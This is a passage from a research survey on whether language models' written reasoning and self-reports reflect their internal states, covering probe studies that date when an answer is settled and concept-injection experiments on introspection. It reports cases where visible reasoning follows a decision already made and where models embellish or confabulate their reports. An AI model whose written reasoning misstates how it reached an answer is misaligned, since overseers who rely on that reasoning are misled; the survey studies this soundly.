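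Even when an answer is forced at every sentence, these figures also depend on how long a new answer must last before it counts. On multiple-choice and numerical problems, the forced answer typically switched and switched back within three sentences two or three times per response. Datta and colleagues therefore counted a new answer only once it had lasted for several sentences. On numerical problems, this moved the last switch earlier, raising the average amount of text after it from 847 tokens to 1,193.

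The last switch in the answer is also visible only in hindsight. A model may check its calculation after that switch, and the check might have overturned the answer even though it confirmed it. Text that left the answer unchanged is therefore not necessarily explanation after the fact.

An early answer can also be a favourite that the model has not fully settled on. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a forecasting model's forced answers with the answers it usually gave after reasoning, and they matched on 67% of questions. But reasoning increased the probability of the leading candidate on about two thirds of questions. The model's stated confidence did not depend on the reasoning.

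Sometimes the written reasoning doesn't show when the answer was settled, so there is no date to compare. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 1,276 decisions in which an agent had to move left, right, up or down. It used forced answers to date the agent's commitment, defined as the first point after which the preferred move never changed, and separately looked for a commitment in the written reasoning. It found a written commitment in only 753 of the decisions. In the other 41%, the text contained no clear statement from which a reader could tell when the agent had made up its mind.

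### Results that date the answer late

On school mathematics problems, models seem to need most of their written steps. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, had Qwen 2.5-3B solve 200 word problems and asked for the answer after each step. The model was right on 2% of problems after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% when it finished its reasoning. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step. The figure for a 7-billion-parameter model was 4.1%.

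These results are compatible with the early dates on MMLU. A model can recall what a historical term means as soon as it has read the question, but it usually has to calculate the answer to a word problem. Datta and colleagues found the same difference between their tasks.

In another experiment, Garcia found a problem that affects forced answering. Models read a correct worked solution whose last line gave a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer every time, the 3B version did so in 63% of cases, and the 32B version did so in only 1%. If a model's reasoning already contains a line such as "so the total is 42", a forced answer of 42 may just repeat that line. The forced answer would then show when the line was written, and it would come from the visible text rather than a separate internal state.

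Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, dated a different kind of decision to late in the reasoning. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak or stay silent. To see how much the conversation alone revealed about the decision, they trained a simple classifier on its words, which scored 0.631 on the same scale as the probes above. A probe on the model's activations before it reasoned scored only slightly better, at 0.664. The score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

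Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to give its decision without reasoning. In this version, a probe on the last part of the prompt scored 0.997. Their method can therefore detect an early decision when there is one, which makes it more credible that the reasoning model decides late.

Their probes also suggest that different parts of one explanation can describe things that happened at different times. Each conversation called for one of five kinds of contribution, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept. Before the reasoning began, a probe identified the right kind about half the time, compared with 20% by chance. By the end of the reasoning, its accuracy had fallen to about a third. If the model wrote "the group has the wrong deadline, so I should speak", the first half might describe something it had detected while reading the conversation, and the second half a decision it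 made much later. However, the kind of contribution needed is a feature of the conversation, so the probe's early accuracy may reflect little more than the model's comprehension.

The jump to 0.976 may occur because the probe detects the model's written conclusion, which usually appears by the end of the reasoning, rather than a hidden decision. The result is also based on 196 examples and four positions within the reasoning. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, they found a modest early signal beyond what could be inferred from the text.

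Researchers cut the model's reasoning short to test whether it affected the decision. This changed many decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disturbing the format. Still, the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer than filler did to those the model made with the full reasoning, so the content had a modest influence.

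Two further studies suggest that the answer is settled late. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gave models increasingly large portions of their own reasoning and measured the probability of the answer they had originally given. In nearly all models, this probability rose as the portion approached the whole. The paper takes this as evidence that models use their reasoning, though a conclusion written near the end would also raise the probability. In Dalton's arithmetic experiments, the model's forced answer usually became correct and stayed correct only near the end. Dalton warns that a probe's early success doesn't show that the model prefers the answer at that point, or that the preference would survive the remaining computation.

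### The next word or the final answer?

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) raised a more basic objection to dating decisions with probes. A model that weighs several candidates writes their names as it goes, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. If the name is also the final answer, a probe can predict the answer correctly by detecting the word about to appear, whether or not the model has decided anything.

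To separate these possibilities, the researchers looked for places where the next name and the final answer differ. They gave Qwen3.5-4B logic puzzles with several candidates, none of which stood out on the surface. In each solution that reached the right answer, they took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the reasoning had not yet named the right one. They then trained two probes of the same design on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer.

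The two probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a random guess that excludes the right one succeeds 1/(K − 1) of the time. Averaged over the puzzles, chance was .186 for the final answer and .234 for the next name.

The probe for the next name was right in .966 of cases and the probe for the final answer in .221, which was too close to chance to count as a detection. The researchers subtract the chance level from each score and compare the remainders:

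(.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) ≈ .70

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with scores of .867 and .240. In Qwen3.5-4B, the pattern also held in earlier layers, so it was not limited to the last layer, whose output is used to predict the next token.

Han and colleagues also probed for the final answer as the model approached its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion, the probe identified it in 18.2% of cases, about the level of chance. This rose to 39.3% four tokens before the answer and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. A researcher who probed only the last token before the answer could correctly report that the answer was readable in advance, but only by one token.

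A weak probe might have missed the final answer. To test this, the researchers added a vector for the right candidate to the activations and retrained the probe. It recovered the answer in 97.5% of cases at full strength and 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, so it could detect at least this kind of signal. The model might still have encoded its answer in some other way.

In an exploratory experiment, researchers copied the activation from just before one candidate's name to just before another's. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. This fits the idea that the next name and the final answer are largely separate, although the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect. Their attempt to steer the final answer failed a check, since it changed no answers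 even when applied just before the model answered, so they draw no conclusion about cause from that attempt.

### A setting where the order reverses

The same researchers then found the opposite result in another case. They ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with reasoning switched on and, like Boppana and colleagues, used an attention probe over all the text so far. They tested every position in the reasoning where the model was about to name an option other than its final choice. The probe for the next option improved on always guessing the most common letter by .230, and the probe for the final answer improved on it by .628.

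The probe already beat the baseline by .402 at positions before the model had referred to any option, so it was not just copying the final answer from the text. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer about 80% of the time and the correct one about 12%, which means it was tracking the model's choice rather than solving the question itself.

The final answer is an easier target than the next option because it stays the same throughout a response, while the next option keeps changing. The difference between .230 and .628 therefore doesn't measure how much information the model holds about each.

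Nobody knows why the order reversed. The model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed between the two settings. Han and colleagues tried to vary the model and the task separately, but their probes for the next name did not train reliably on the logic puzzles under the new method. They stress that such a failure is not evidence either way about whether the information is there.

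Their objection is strongest for a probe placed in the middle of a discussion of candidates. It is weaker for R1's answer about the "New World Order", which was readable directly after the prompt, before the model wrote that it needed to recall the term. Han and colleagues say that their results are compatible with those of Boppana and colleagues, but change the inference from a readable answer to a decision.

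### What a date of decision requires

A successful probe can show that information about the final answer was available by a certain point, but the information may have been present earlier in a form the probe could not detect. Researchers also need to show that the probe does better than a classifier that sees only the text, and that it is not just picking up the next word. The same caution applies to two kinds of evidence covered in later sections: the Jacobian lens, which lists words a model is disposed to write, and signs that a model has computed an answer before it calls a tool.

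Dating a decision requires evidence about what the model would do. If researchers stop the model at the proposed date or any later point, it should give the same answer it gives at the end. To find out whether the early state caused that answer, they could alter the state only at that position and see whether the answer changes. They could also replace the reasoning that follows with a good argument for another option. If the model then switches, it had a preference at the earlier date but had not settled on an answer.

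Suppose R1 wrote "I compared all four options and concluded that B was right" after the question about the "New World Order". The first part would be true, because the comparisons are in the text. The second part implies that the comparisons led to B, although B was readable before R1 had made any of them. The comparisons might still have served as a check, but finding out would require an experiment that changed them. A similar sentence about the written steps would more likely be accurate for a word problem like those Garcia used.

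All of these methods compare a model's internal state with its written reasoning. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

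## Naming a concept injected into the activations

When a model writes out no reasoning, researchers have to compare its self-report with its activations, which they must first interpret. Concept injection avoids that step because researchers choose the concept they add to the activations. Lindsey used it to test whether Claude models can notice an injected concept and whether they can name it. Later studies found that these two abilities are largely separate, so a model can correctly report an injection but misidentify the concept.

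### Lindsey's injected thoughts

Lindsey made vectors for 50 words, such as "dust", using the subtraction described earlier for "bread". Lindsey took the activations for each word at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average for 100 other words. A few demonstrations instead used the difference in activations between two prompts, such as one in capital letters and a control prompt.

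Every trial used the same short conversation. A researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half the trials. The prompt already includes the model's answer, "Ok". The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

In an injection trial, software adds the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from the line break before the question through every later token, including those the model writes. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread evenly through each model. Sham trials leave the vector out.

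Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the right concept or something closely related. The claim had to come before or with the concept word. So a reply failed if it denied noticing anything, mentioned dust, and then said dust was the injected thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials. Opus 4.1 did best when the vector was injected about two thirds of the way through its layers, at a strength of 2 or 4. It often missed weaker injections, and with stronger ones the concept dominated its replies. After one strong injection of "dust", it wrote about a faint speck of dust as though it could see one.

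None of the production models, the versions Anthropic released to customers, reported an injection in 100 sham trials. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even so, when Opus 4.1 reported a thought in this setting, an injection had very probably occurred. Its denials were less informative because it also denied many real injections.

Opus 4.1 was best at recognising abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but it sometimes also recognised famous people, countries, objects and verbs. It was much worse at detecting random vectors. It noticed none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and at that length it reported an injection in 9 of 100 trials.

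Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at a strength of 4. For both random and reversed vectors, the models named words such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no clear pattern. Nobody knows what such vectors represent in a model, so we can't be certain that these names are wrong. Lindsey suspects that the models made the names up, but thinks the detection may still be genuine.

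Lindsey also tested two simpler explanations. The first was that the injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey put 20 unrelated questions to Opus 4.1 whose correct answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and injections did not make it say yes more often. The second was that the vector makes the model more likely to mention the concept, and that claiming to detect an injection is just the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

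However, Opus 4.1 did much worse without the explanation in the prompt. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

### The "all caps" reply

In one demonstration, Lindsey injected the vector for capital letters into Opus 4.1. The model replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense" and said it stood out unnaturally.

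The claim that there was an injected thought is true, and it is grounded because the model denied detecting anything when the vector was absent. The claim about loudness also fits well, since people use capital letters to shout in writing. Lindsey regards these two claims as verified and the rest of the reply as possible embellishment.

The claim about intensity might be true. The researchers know how strong the injection was, but one trial cannot show whether the model's description depended on that strength. They could test this by varying the strength and checking whether the description changes with it. The phrase about standing out unnaturally is harder to assess, because a model whose prompt mentions injected thoughts could easily produce it whether or not it was true. Lindsey thinks the prompt probably encouraged both descriptions.

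Claims about how a thought felt are even harder to check. After researchers injected a vector for "constellations", Opus 4.1 wrote that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. The topic is right, but the vector represented constellations in general, and the experiment measured nothing that could confirm or refute "vividly".

The order of the words in the "all caps" reply helps date the recognition. Before the model wrote that it noticed something, the visible text was the same as in a sham trial and contained nothing about capital letters or loudness, so the model could not have inferred the injection by reading its own reply. Whatever made it write "I notice" instead of "I don't detect" was already in its activations. The recognition must have formed in layers above the one that received the vector, after the line break where the injection began and before the reply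 departed from the usual denial.

A reply about amphitheaters shows why it matters whether the model reports an injected thought before or after writing the word. When the vector was injected into a later layer, Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. The final report is correct, but by then the model could read the word in its own text, and it may have recognized the concept only after writing it.

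This argument dates the model's detection of the injection but not its naming of the concept. By the time a reply names the concept, the vector has been influencing the text for several words, and it may simply have made the concept's name more likely. Lindsey similarly argues that once a model has detected an injection, it is unsurprising that it then talks about the concept, because adding a concept vector usually has that effect.

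### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the injection layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in sham trials, where nothing was injected, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

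When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 wrong names). "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong name, at 21%. The other wrong names tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the models had some access to the concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it. They conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that a model detects that something unusual has happened but not what it is.

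The grading weakens the argument from wrong guesses. The grader counted closely associated words as correct, such as "weather" when the concept was "lightning", and was told to mark a name wrong only if it was clearly unrelated, so near misses were rarely counted as wrong. The low rate of correct names is stronger evidence because it stayed low despite this lenient grading.

The word "apple" seems to come at least partly from training. When asked to "Name a word" with nothing injected, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama also named apples after injections, even though it hardly ever answers such requests with "apple".

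Lederman and Mahowald ran two further experiments that separated detection from identification. In the first, they replaced the model's "Ok" in the prompt with the concept word, such as "Bread". There were still no false alarms. For injections at layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest rise in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%. A correct name in this condition could come from the injected vector or the word in the conversation, so it is weak evidence of what the model could read from its activations.

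In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it while Qwen wrote. Detection rates hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or above. When injection at those layers continued during the reply, a correct name therefore depended partly on the vector still acting and was not purely a report of Qwen's state when the question came.

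Results from one model are evidence that naming an injected concept can be more than a side effect of the vector. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B named the exact concept in 31.3% of trials when asked about its thoughts, but in only 3.3% under the same injection when the prompt measured the effect of steering alone. If the injection had only made the model more likely to write the concept's name, the two rates should have been closer. Among the models that followed the second prompt, only Gemma showed this advantage.

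The detection results also need some caution because, at many layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed this of itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. Lederman and Mahowald attribute the "yes" answers at those layers to a bias created by the prompt, and focused their later experiments on layers where the two rates differed. They once took that difference as evidence of direct access, but lost confidence when a longer prompt about Qwen itself lowered the rate of "yes" answers much as asking about another model had.

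### Are early guesses more often wrong?

Lederman and Mahowald also measured how far into a reply Qwen named a concept. Wrong names, whether "apple" or another word, appeared around the twelfth word on average. Right names came later, around the fifteenth word for injections at layer 20 and the forty-third for injections at layer 35. When a grading model read the replies word by word, it usually found the claim of detection first, then the wrong names, and then the right ones. In many replies, the claim of detection was clear from the first token.

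This delay could help a reader tell correct names from wrong ones at layer 35, where the gap is about 30 words, but at layer 20 the gap is only about three words. Both figures are averages, so individual replies may differ. The researchers did not test how well a cut-off, such as ignoring any concept named in the first 20 words, would separate correct names from wrong ones in new replies.

A model that names an injected concept late can also be right because it inferred the concept from its own earlier words. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 took almost 50 words to suggest "poetry" after an injection of that concept. By then it had described the thought as "a gentle intrusion or a whisper", and the vector may have shaped that wording. If the model worked out the concept partly from this description, the name would be accurate but would not meet the internality criterion.

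Researchers could check for this by giving another model the text before the name and asking it to guess the concept. They could also stop the injection before the reply begins. Lederman and Mahowald did this in their second experiment and found that it made no clear difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept for injections at layers 20 to 40, which include all the layers in the timing experiment. The correct names that appeared late in the timing experiment may therefore draw on keys and values stored while Qwen processed the prompt, but we can't tell from the delay alone whether they do.

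Knowing a model's default guesses would probably help more than timing. To find them, researchers could inject nothing, write a claim of detection into the model's reply, let the model finish the sentence, and record the words it names. For Qwen, any answer of "apple" would be suspect as a default guess.

### How the model gets from "no" to "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection in about 38% of trials and gave no false alarms with the standard prompt.

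Gemma's results varied widely around that average. It reported 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never reported 63 others. It did best with distinctive, sensory concepts such as "garlic" and "scorpions" and never detected "irony", whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns. Gemma's successful replies were also mixed reports. After an injection of "garlic", it named the concept correctly but added that it could practically smell the garlic.

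The false-alarm rate also depended on the trial number. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10. When they used some higher numbers, the model began to report injections that had not happened, and "Trial 30" reliably led it to report "apples".

To find the mechanism, Macar and colleagues focused on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately. They used substitute components to split the MLPs' computation into features, much as in the attribution graphs for the Dallas example, and examined these features at the last token before the reply.

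Some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, promote the answer "No". Many are also active around negative answers in ordinary text. The gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection gets stronger, whether the vector points in its usual direction or the opposite one.

A much larger group of features in the layers just after the injection suppresses the gates. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as a vector injected in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections or changes of subject in informal writing. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes only a little, but when their combined effect weakens the gates enough, the model no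 longer gives its default "No".

The researchers tested this account by intervening on the features. When they set the most important gates in injection trials back to their activity without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, Gemma reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Removing the injection's effect on the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

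These results allow more exact dating than the wording of a reply does. In Gemma, the evidence builds up from layer 38 onwards and the gates respond to it between layers 45 and 61, all at the last token before the model writes anything. This account is incomplete, since some detection remained after the researchers reset the gates.

Naming an injected concept works differently from detecting it. To measure naming separately, Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let the model fill in the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so most of the information about the concept reached the reply by another route. Detection was highest when the vector was injected into the middle layers, while naming improved towards the late layers. Near the end of the model, a vector for "bread" can lead almost directly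 to the word, much like the stimulation in Lindsey's "love" example.

A sceptic could still suspect that the concepts Gemma detects simply point in a direction that makes it say yes. Macar and colleagues tested this by splitting each concept vector v into two parts:

v = (v · d)d + r

The direction d, scaled to length 1, separates the concepts Gemma detects often from those it detects rarely, and r is what remains of a concept's vector after removing its component along d. For concepts that Gemma detected often, replacing the component along d with that of a rarely detected concept lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%. Replacing r instead lowered it to 44.4%. If a single direction were responsible, replacing r should have had little effect.

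The role of attention is less clear. Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much for detecting an injection, but Zou and colleagues traced reports in three model families to two small groups of heads, one for detecting an injection and one for locating it. Zou and colleagues' task also required the model to locate the injection, which may depend more on attention, but no experiment has directly compared the two tasks.

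### Training and the willingness to report

The tendency to say "no" in sham trials comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. Lindsey found the same problem in Claude models without post-training, none of which had a detection rate higher than its false-alarm rate.

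Macar and colleagues narrowed down when this ability emerges using OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, was not enough. The ability appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model is trained on pairs of replies to the same request to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then ran their own versions of the training with 5,000 pairs.

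| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, developers' version | −11.5 |
| DPO, developers' version | +9.8 |
| DPO, researchers' version | +14.4 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies shuffled at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected replies swapped | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred replies only | −13.5 |

A negative value means that the model reported injections more often when there was none than when there was one. The improvement seems to come from comparing better replies with worse ones, since imitating the better replies alone did not help. The subject of the replies mattered less, and training only on mathematics or only on code still had some effect. The researchers do not know why such comparisons teach a model to tell injection trials from sham trials.

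Models can do a related task without any post-training. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a base version of OLMo nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked which sentence was different. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model chose correctly in 89.6% of trials, compared with 11.1% by chance. Accuracy dropped to 37.7% when the injection came six layers later.

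Every trial in this test contained an injection, so the model never had to decide whether to answer "none". That may be why post-training was unnecessary. Rubin and colleagues also found that the injection's location is easy to read from the activations. Early in training, when the model was still guessing at random, a probe identified the right sentence in 98.3% of trials. It scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. A model may therefore locate an injection from a very simple trace, and its success may not extend to reports about its reasoning.

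Post-training also seems to make models too reluctant to report what they detect. Lederman and Mahowald examined replies in which Qwen and Llama denied a real injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" over "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in sham trials, but the last layers suppressed "yes".

Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction in the activations controls much of a model's refusal behaviour. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from none to 7.3%. If half of all trials contained an injection, about nine in ten of the model's positive reports would still be correct.

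Removing the refusal direction mainly made the model more likely to report a detection, and did not make it better at naming what it detected. Reports with the correct concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1% of injection trials, but fell from about 43% to 38% of all reported detections.

Macar and colleagues got a larger effect by training a single vector and adding it to the model in every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, with the correct report as the target, and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and reports that correctly named the concept rose by 54.7, with no false alarms. Because the added vector is the same in every trial, it cannot supply the names of the new concepts. The researchers think it mostly makes the model more assertive in reporting what it could already detect. If so, many of Gemma's earlier denials came from reluctance to report, not a lack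 of information.

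## Whether the report responds to the internal change or to something else

A single fixed vector made Gemma report far more injections, so its reports must depend partly on a general tendency to say "yes". A model could also produce an accurate report based on the wording of the prompt, or give the same report after any odd input. Researchers have tried to distinguish these influences from the effect of the internal change, mostly in open models, and many of their results are negative.

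### Why accurate reports do not identify their source

Suppose researchers inject anger into a model's activations, tell it so in the prompt, and ask how its morning went. The model writes that everybody kept getting in its way. This answer fits the injected anger, but the model could have written it from reading the word "anger" in the prompt, without using the altered activations.

*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) describes the two possibilities with a pair of formulas, slightly simplified here:

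Grounded report: R = g(H, C, D)

Prompt-bound report: R = f(C, D, label)

R is the report, and H is the altered activations. C is the basic prompt, D is any set of worked examples in it, and the label is the name the prompt gives to the injection, such as "anger". Chance plays a part in both cases.

Reports alone cannot show whether a model is responding to the internal change or to something else. Suppose researchers keep the injection the same and record how often a grounded model gives each answer to each prompt. Another system could look up the prompt in this record and pick an answer at random with the same frequencies. Its reports would have the same distribution even though it never reads an activation, so collecting more reports would not help tell the two systems apart.

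Grounded and prompt-bound reports differ when H changes and the prompt does not. If researchers inject fear while the prompt still says "anger", a grounded report should change to fear and a prompt-bound report should still describe anger. Lindsey's experiment meets this requirement because the prompt never names the concept and is the same in sham trials. A mechanism that reads only the prompt cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.1 answered differently after an injection. But the experiment does not show which property of the altered activations the answer responds to.

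### Reports that follow the examples in the prompt

The same workshop paper tested how far a model's reports follow examples. The researchers steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm and recorded their answers to a set of questions. In a separate run without steering, they asked each model what it would answer if it were steered towards joy, for instance. The prompt included example answers from a different state, such as anger. The researchers then calculated the "source pull":

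source pull = S(report, answer under anger) − S(report, answer under joy)

S measures how many content words two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive value means the report was closer to the wrong state.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| From the wrong state | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Structured format, no label | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
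| Structured format, correct label | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Structured format, false label | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

Examples from the wrong state moved the reports towards that state in all three models. This effect fell to about zero when the model first had to correctly identify which state the examples came from. Falsely labelling the anger examples as joy strengthened the effect in Gemma but not in the other two models.

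These effects are small. The models' real answers under steering scored between −0.75 and −0.96 on the same scale, while their reports without examples scored about −0.02. The models could therefore barely predict their steered answers even when nothing misled them. The researchers also did not steer the models during the report, so they had no altered activations to read. The experiment shows that a model's guesses about its own behaviour shift towards examples in the prompt, but a report on a current injection might be more stable.

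### When an outsider could give the same report

A model can also base an accurate report on its visible output. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to estimate its own temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote a plain sentence about elephants and estimated the setting correctly. With a suitable prompt, it also estimated a high temperature correctly. Comsa and Shanahan counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense.

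The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model can learn about the setting only from the text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore compared a model's estimate of its own temperature with the estimate of another model given the same prompt and text. The model did no better than the other model, and neither did better than chance. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the estimates followed the style of the sentence, so a model told to write something "factual" usually reported a low temperature.

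Song and colleagues propose a stricter standard for introspection, under which a model's report must be more reliable than anything an outsider could produce with the same amount of computation or less. Temperature is an unusually easy case for this standard because a model has no internal way to determine it, so the negative result is weak evidence about states that do exist in a model's activations.

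Singh and colleagues applied a similar standard to activations. They examined labels that simple classifiers could predict from the input, and they also re-examined a test of conflicting beliefs, in which a model has learned that the capital of France is Paris but the prompt gives Rome instead. The original researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group from examples.

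Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the initial representations of "France" and "Rome", without the sentence containing the false claim. It predicted the groups at least as well as the models did. For Gemma-3-27B, it was right 57% of the time about how strongly the activations favoured the true answer, compared with 48% for the model itself. The researchers suspect that simple properties, such as how common a name is, are enough to predict the groups.

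In the original test, injecting a vector for the false answer also changed the model's prediction in the expected direction, which seemed to show that the model was monitoring its beliefs. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may have predicted the group from the two names, and that the injection altered its representation of one of them. In that case, the prediction would depend on an internal state, but not on the strength of the belief it was supposed to describe.

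### An obsessive prompt instead of an injection

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection rules out the input as an explanation, since the text stays the same. But they object that in every trial where someone altered the model's activations, the model is also in an unusual state, so a correct "yes" could be a response to either the alteration or the unusual state.

To separate them, the researchers added a third condition, which they call "gaslight". They begin the prompt by telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept, must bring it up in every response and should think about it constantly, but they don't alter its activations. They then give the model the usual explanation of injected thoughts and ask what it detects.

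When the only options were an injection or no injection, Gemma-3-27B never reported an injection in ordinary trials. It reported an injection in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and in 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also often falsely reported an injection when given this prompt.

With only two options, "injection" may simply be the closest available description of a strange prompt. The researchers therefore let the models choose "prompt manipulation" as well. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one of the two wordings they tried:

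| What happened | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 40.2% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Obsessive prompt | 17.3% | 27.7% | 55.0% |
| Nothing | 11.7% | 22.3% | 66.1% |

Llama reported some kind of interference much more often after an injection than after the obsessive prompt, but it was poor at identifying which had happened. When it reported interference after a real injection, it chose "injection" only about half the time. With the other wording, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

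Not all of these errors are failures of introspection. The obsessive lines were in the prompt, where any reader could see them, yet Llama reported in 55% of these trials that nothing had happened. It may have misunderstood the task, or may not have classed such instructions as manipulation. The results with two options are better evidence that a report of an "injected thought" can have a cause other than an injection.

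### Does detecting an anomaly count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues also require more than correctly distinguishing injections from prompts. They define introspection as second-order computation, in which one part of a model represents something about another part, such as "my normal representation was manipulated". A model that judges whether a film review is positive also uses its internal states, but nobody would say it is examining them. The researchers compare this to the difference between an ordinary computer program, which uses values stored in memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

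Several kinds of evidence would support second-order computation. An internal signal that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality, and the model should use it elsewhere, for example to hedge its answers. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal from its usual cue. If the cue is large activations, researchers could create large activations without an injection, and injections that leave activations at their normal size.

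The test with the obsessive prompt does not meet this standard either, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A model could monitor its state without knowing what caused it, or it could recognise some sign of an injection without representing anything about itself.

Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between introspection and detecting an anomaly. They argue that, under Lindsey's four criteria, detecting an internally caused change counts as introspective access if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words. They found a circuit that can block a report even when information about the injection's position is available, and they take this as evidence against a direct translation.

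They also argue that the models don't simply detect any anomaly. When they replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length, Qwen3-4B reported a change in 3.4% of trials, about the same as the 3.3% without injection. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B reported changes slightly less often than without injection. A detector that responded to any large deviation should have responded to these vectors.

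Zou and colleagues selected from a large vocabulary the 300 concepts whose injections the models located best, but they did not select the random vectors this way. The comparison shows that a vector's length alone is not enough, though it may exaggerate the difference between concepts and other directions. A fairer comparison would use concepts chosen at random.

In another control, they changed a word in the visible list instead of the activations. The models picked out the changed word in at most 11.1% of trials, so an out-of-place word probably doesn't explain the reports. This result doesn't contradict that of Singh and colleagues, because one odd word among ten is a much weaker disturbance than a page of instructions about an obsession.

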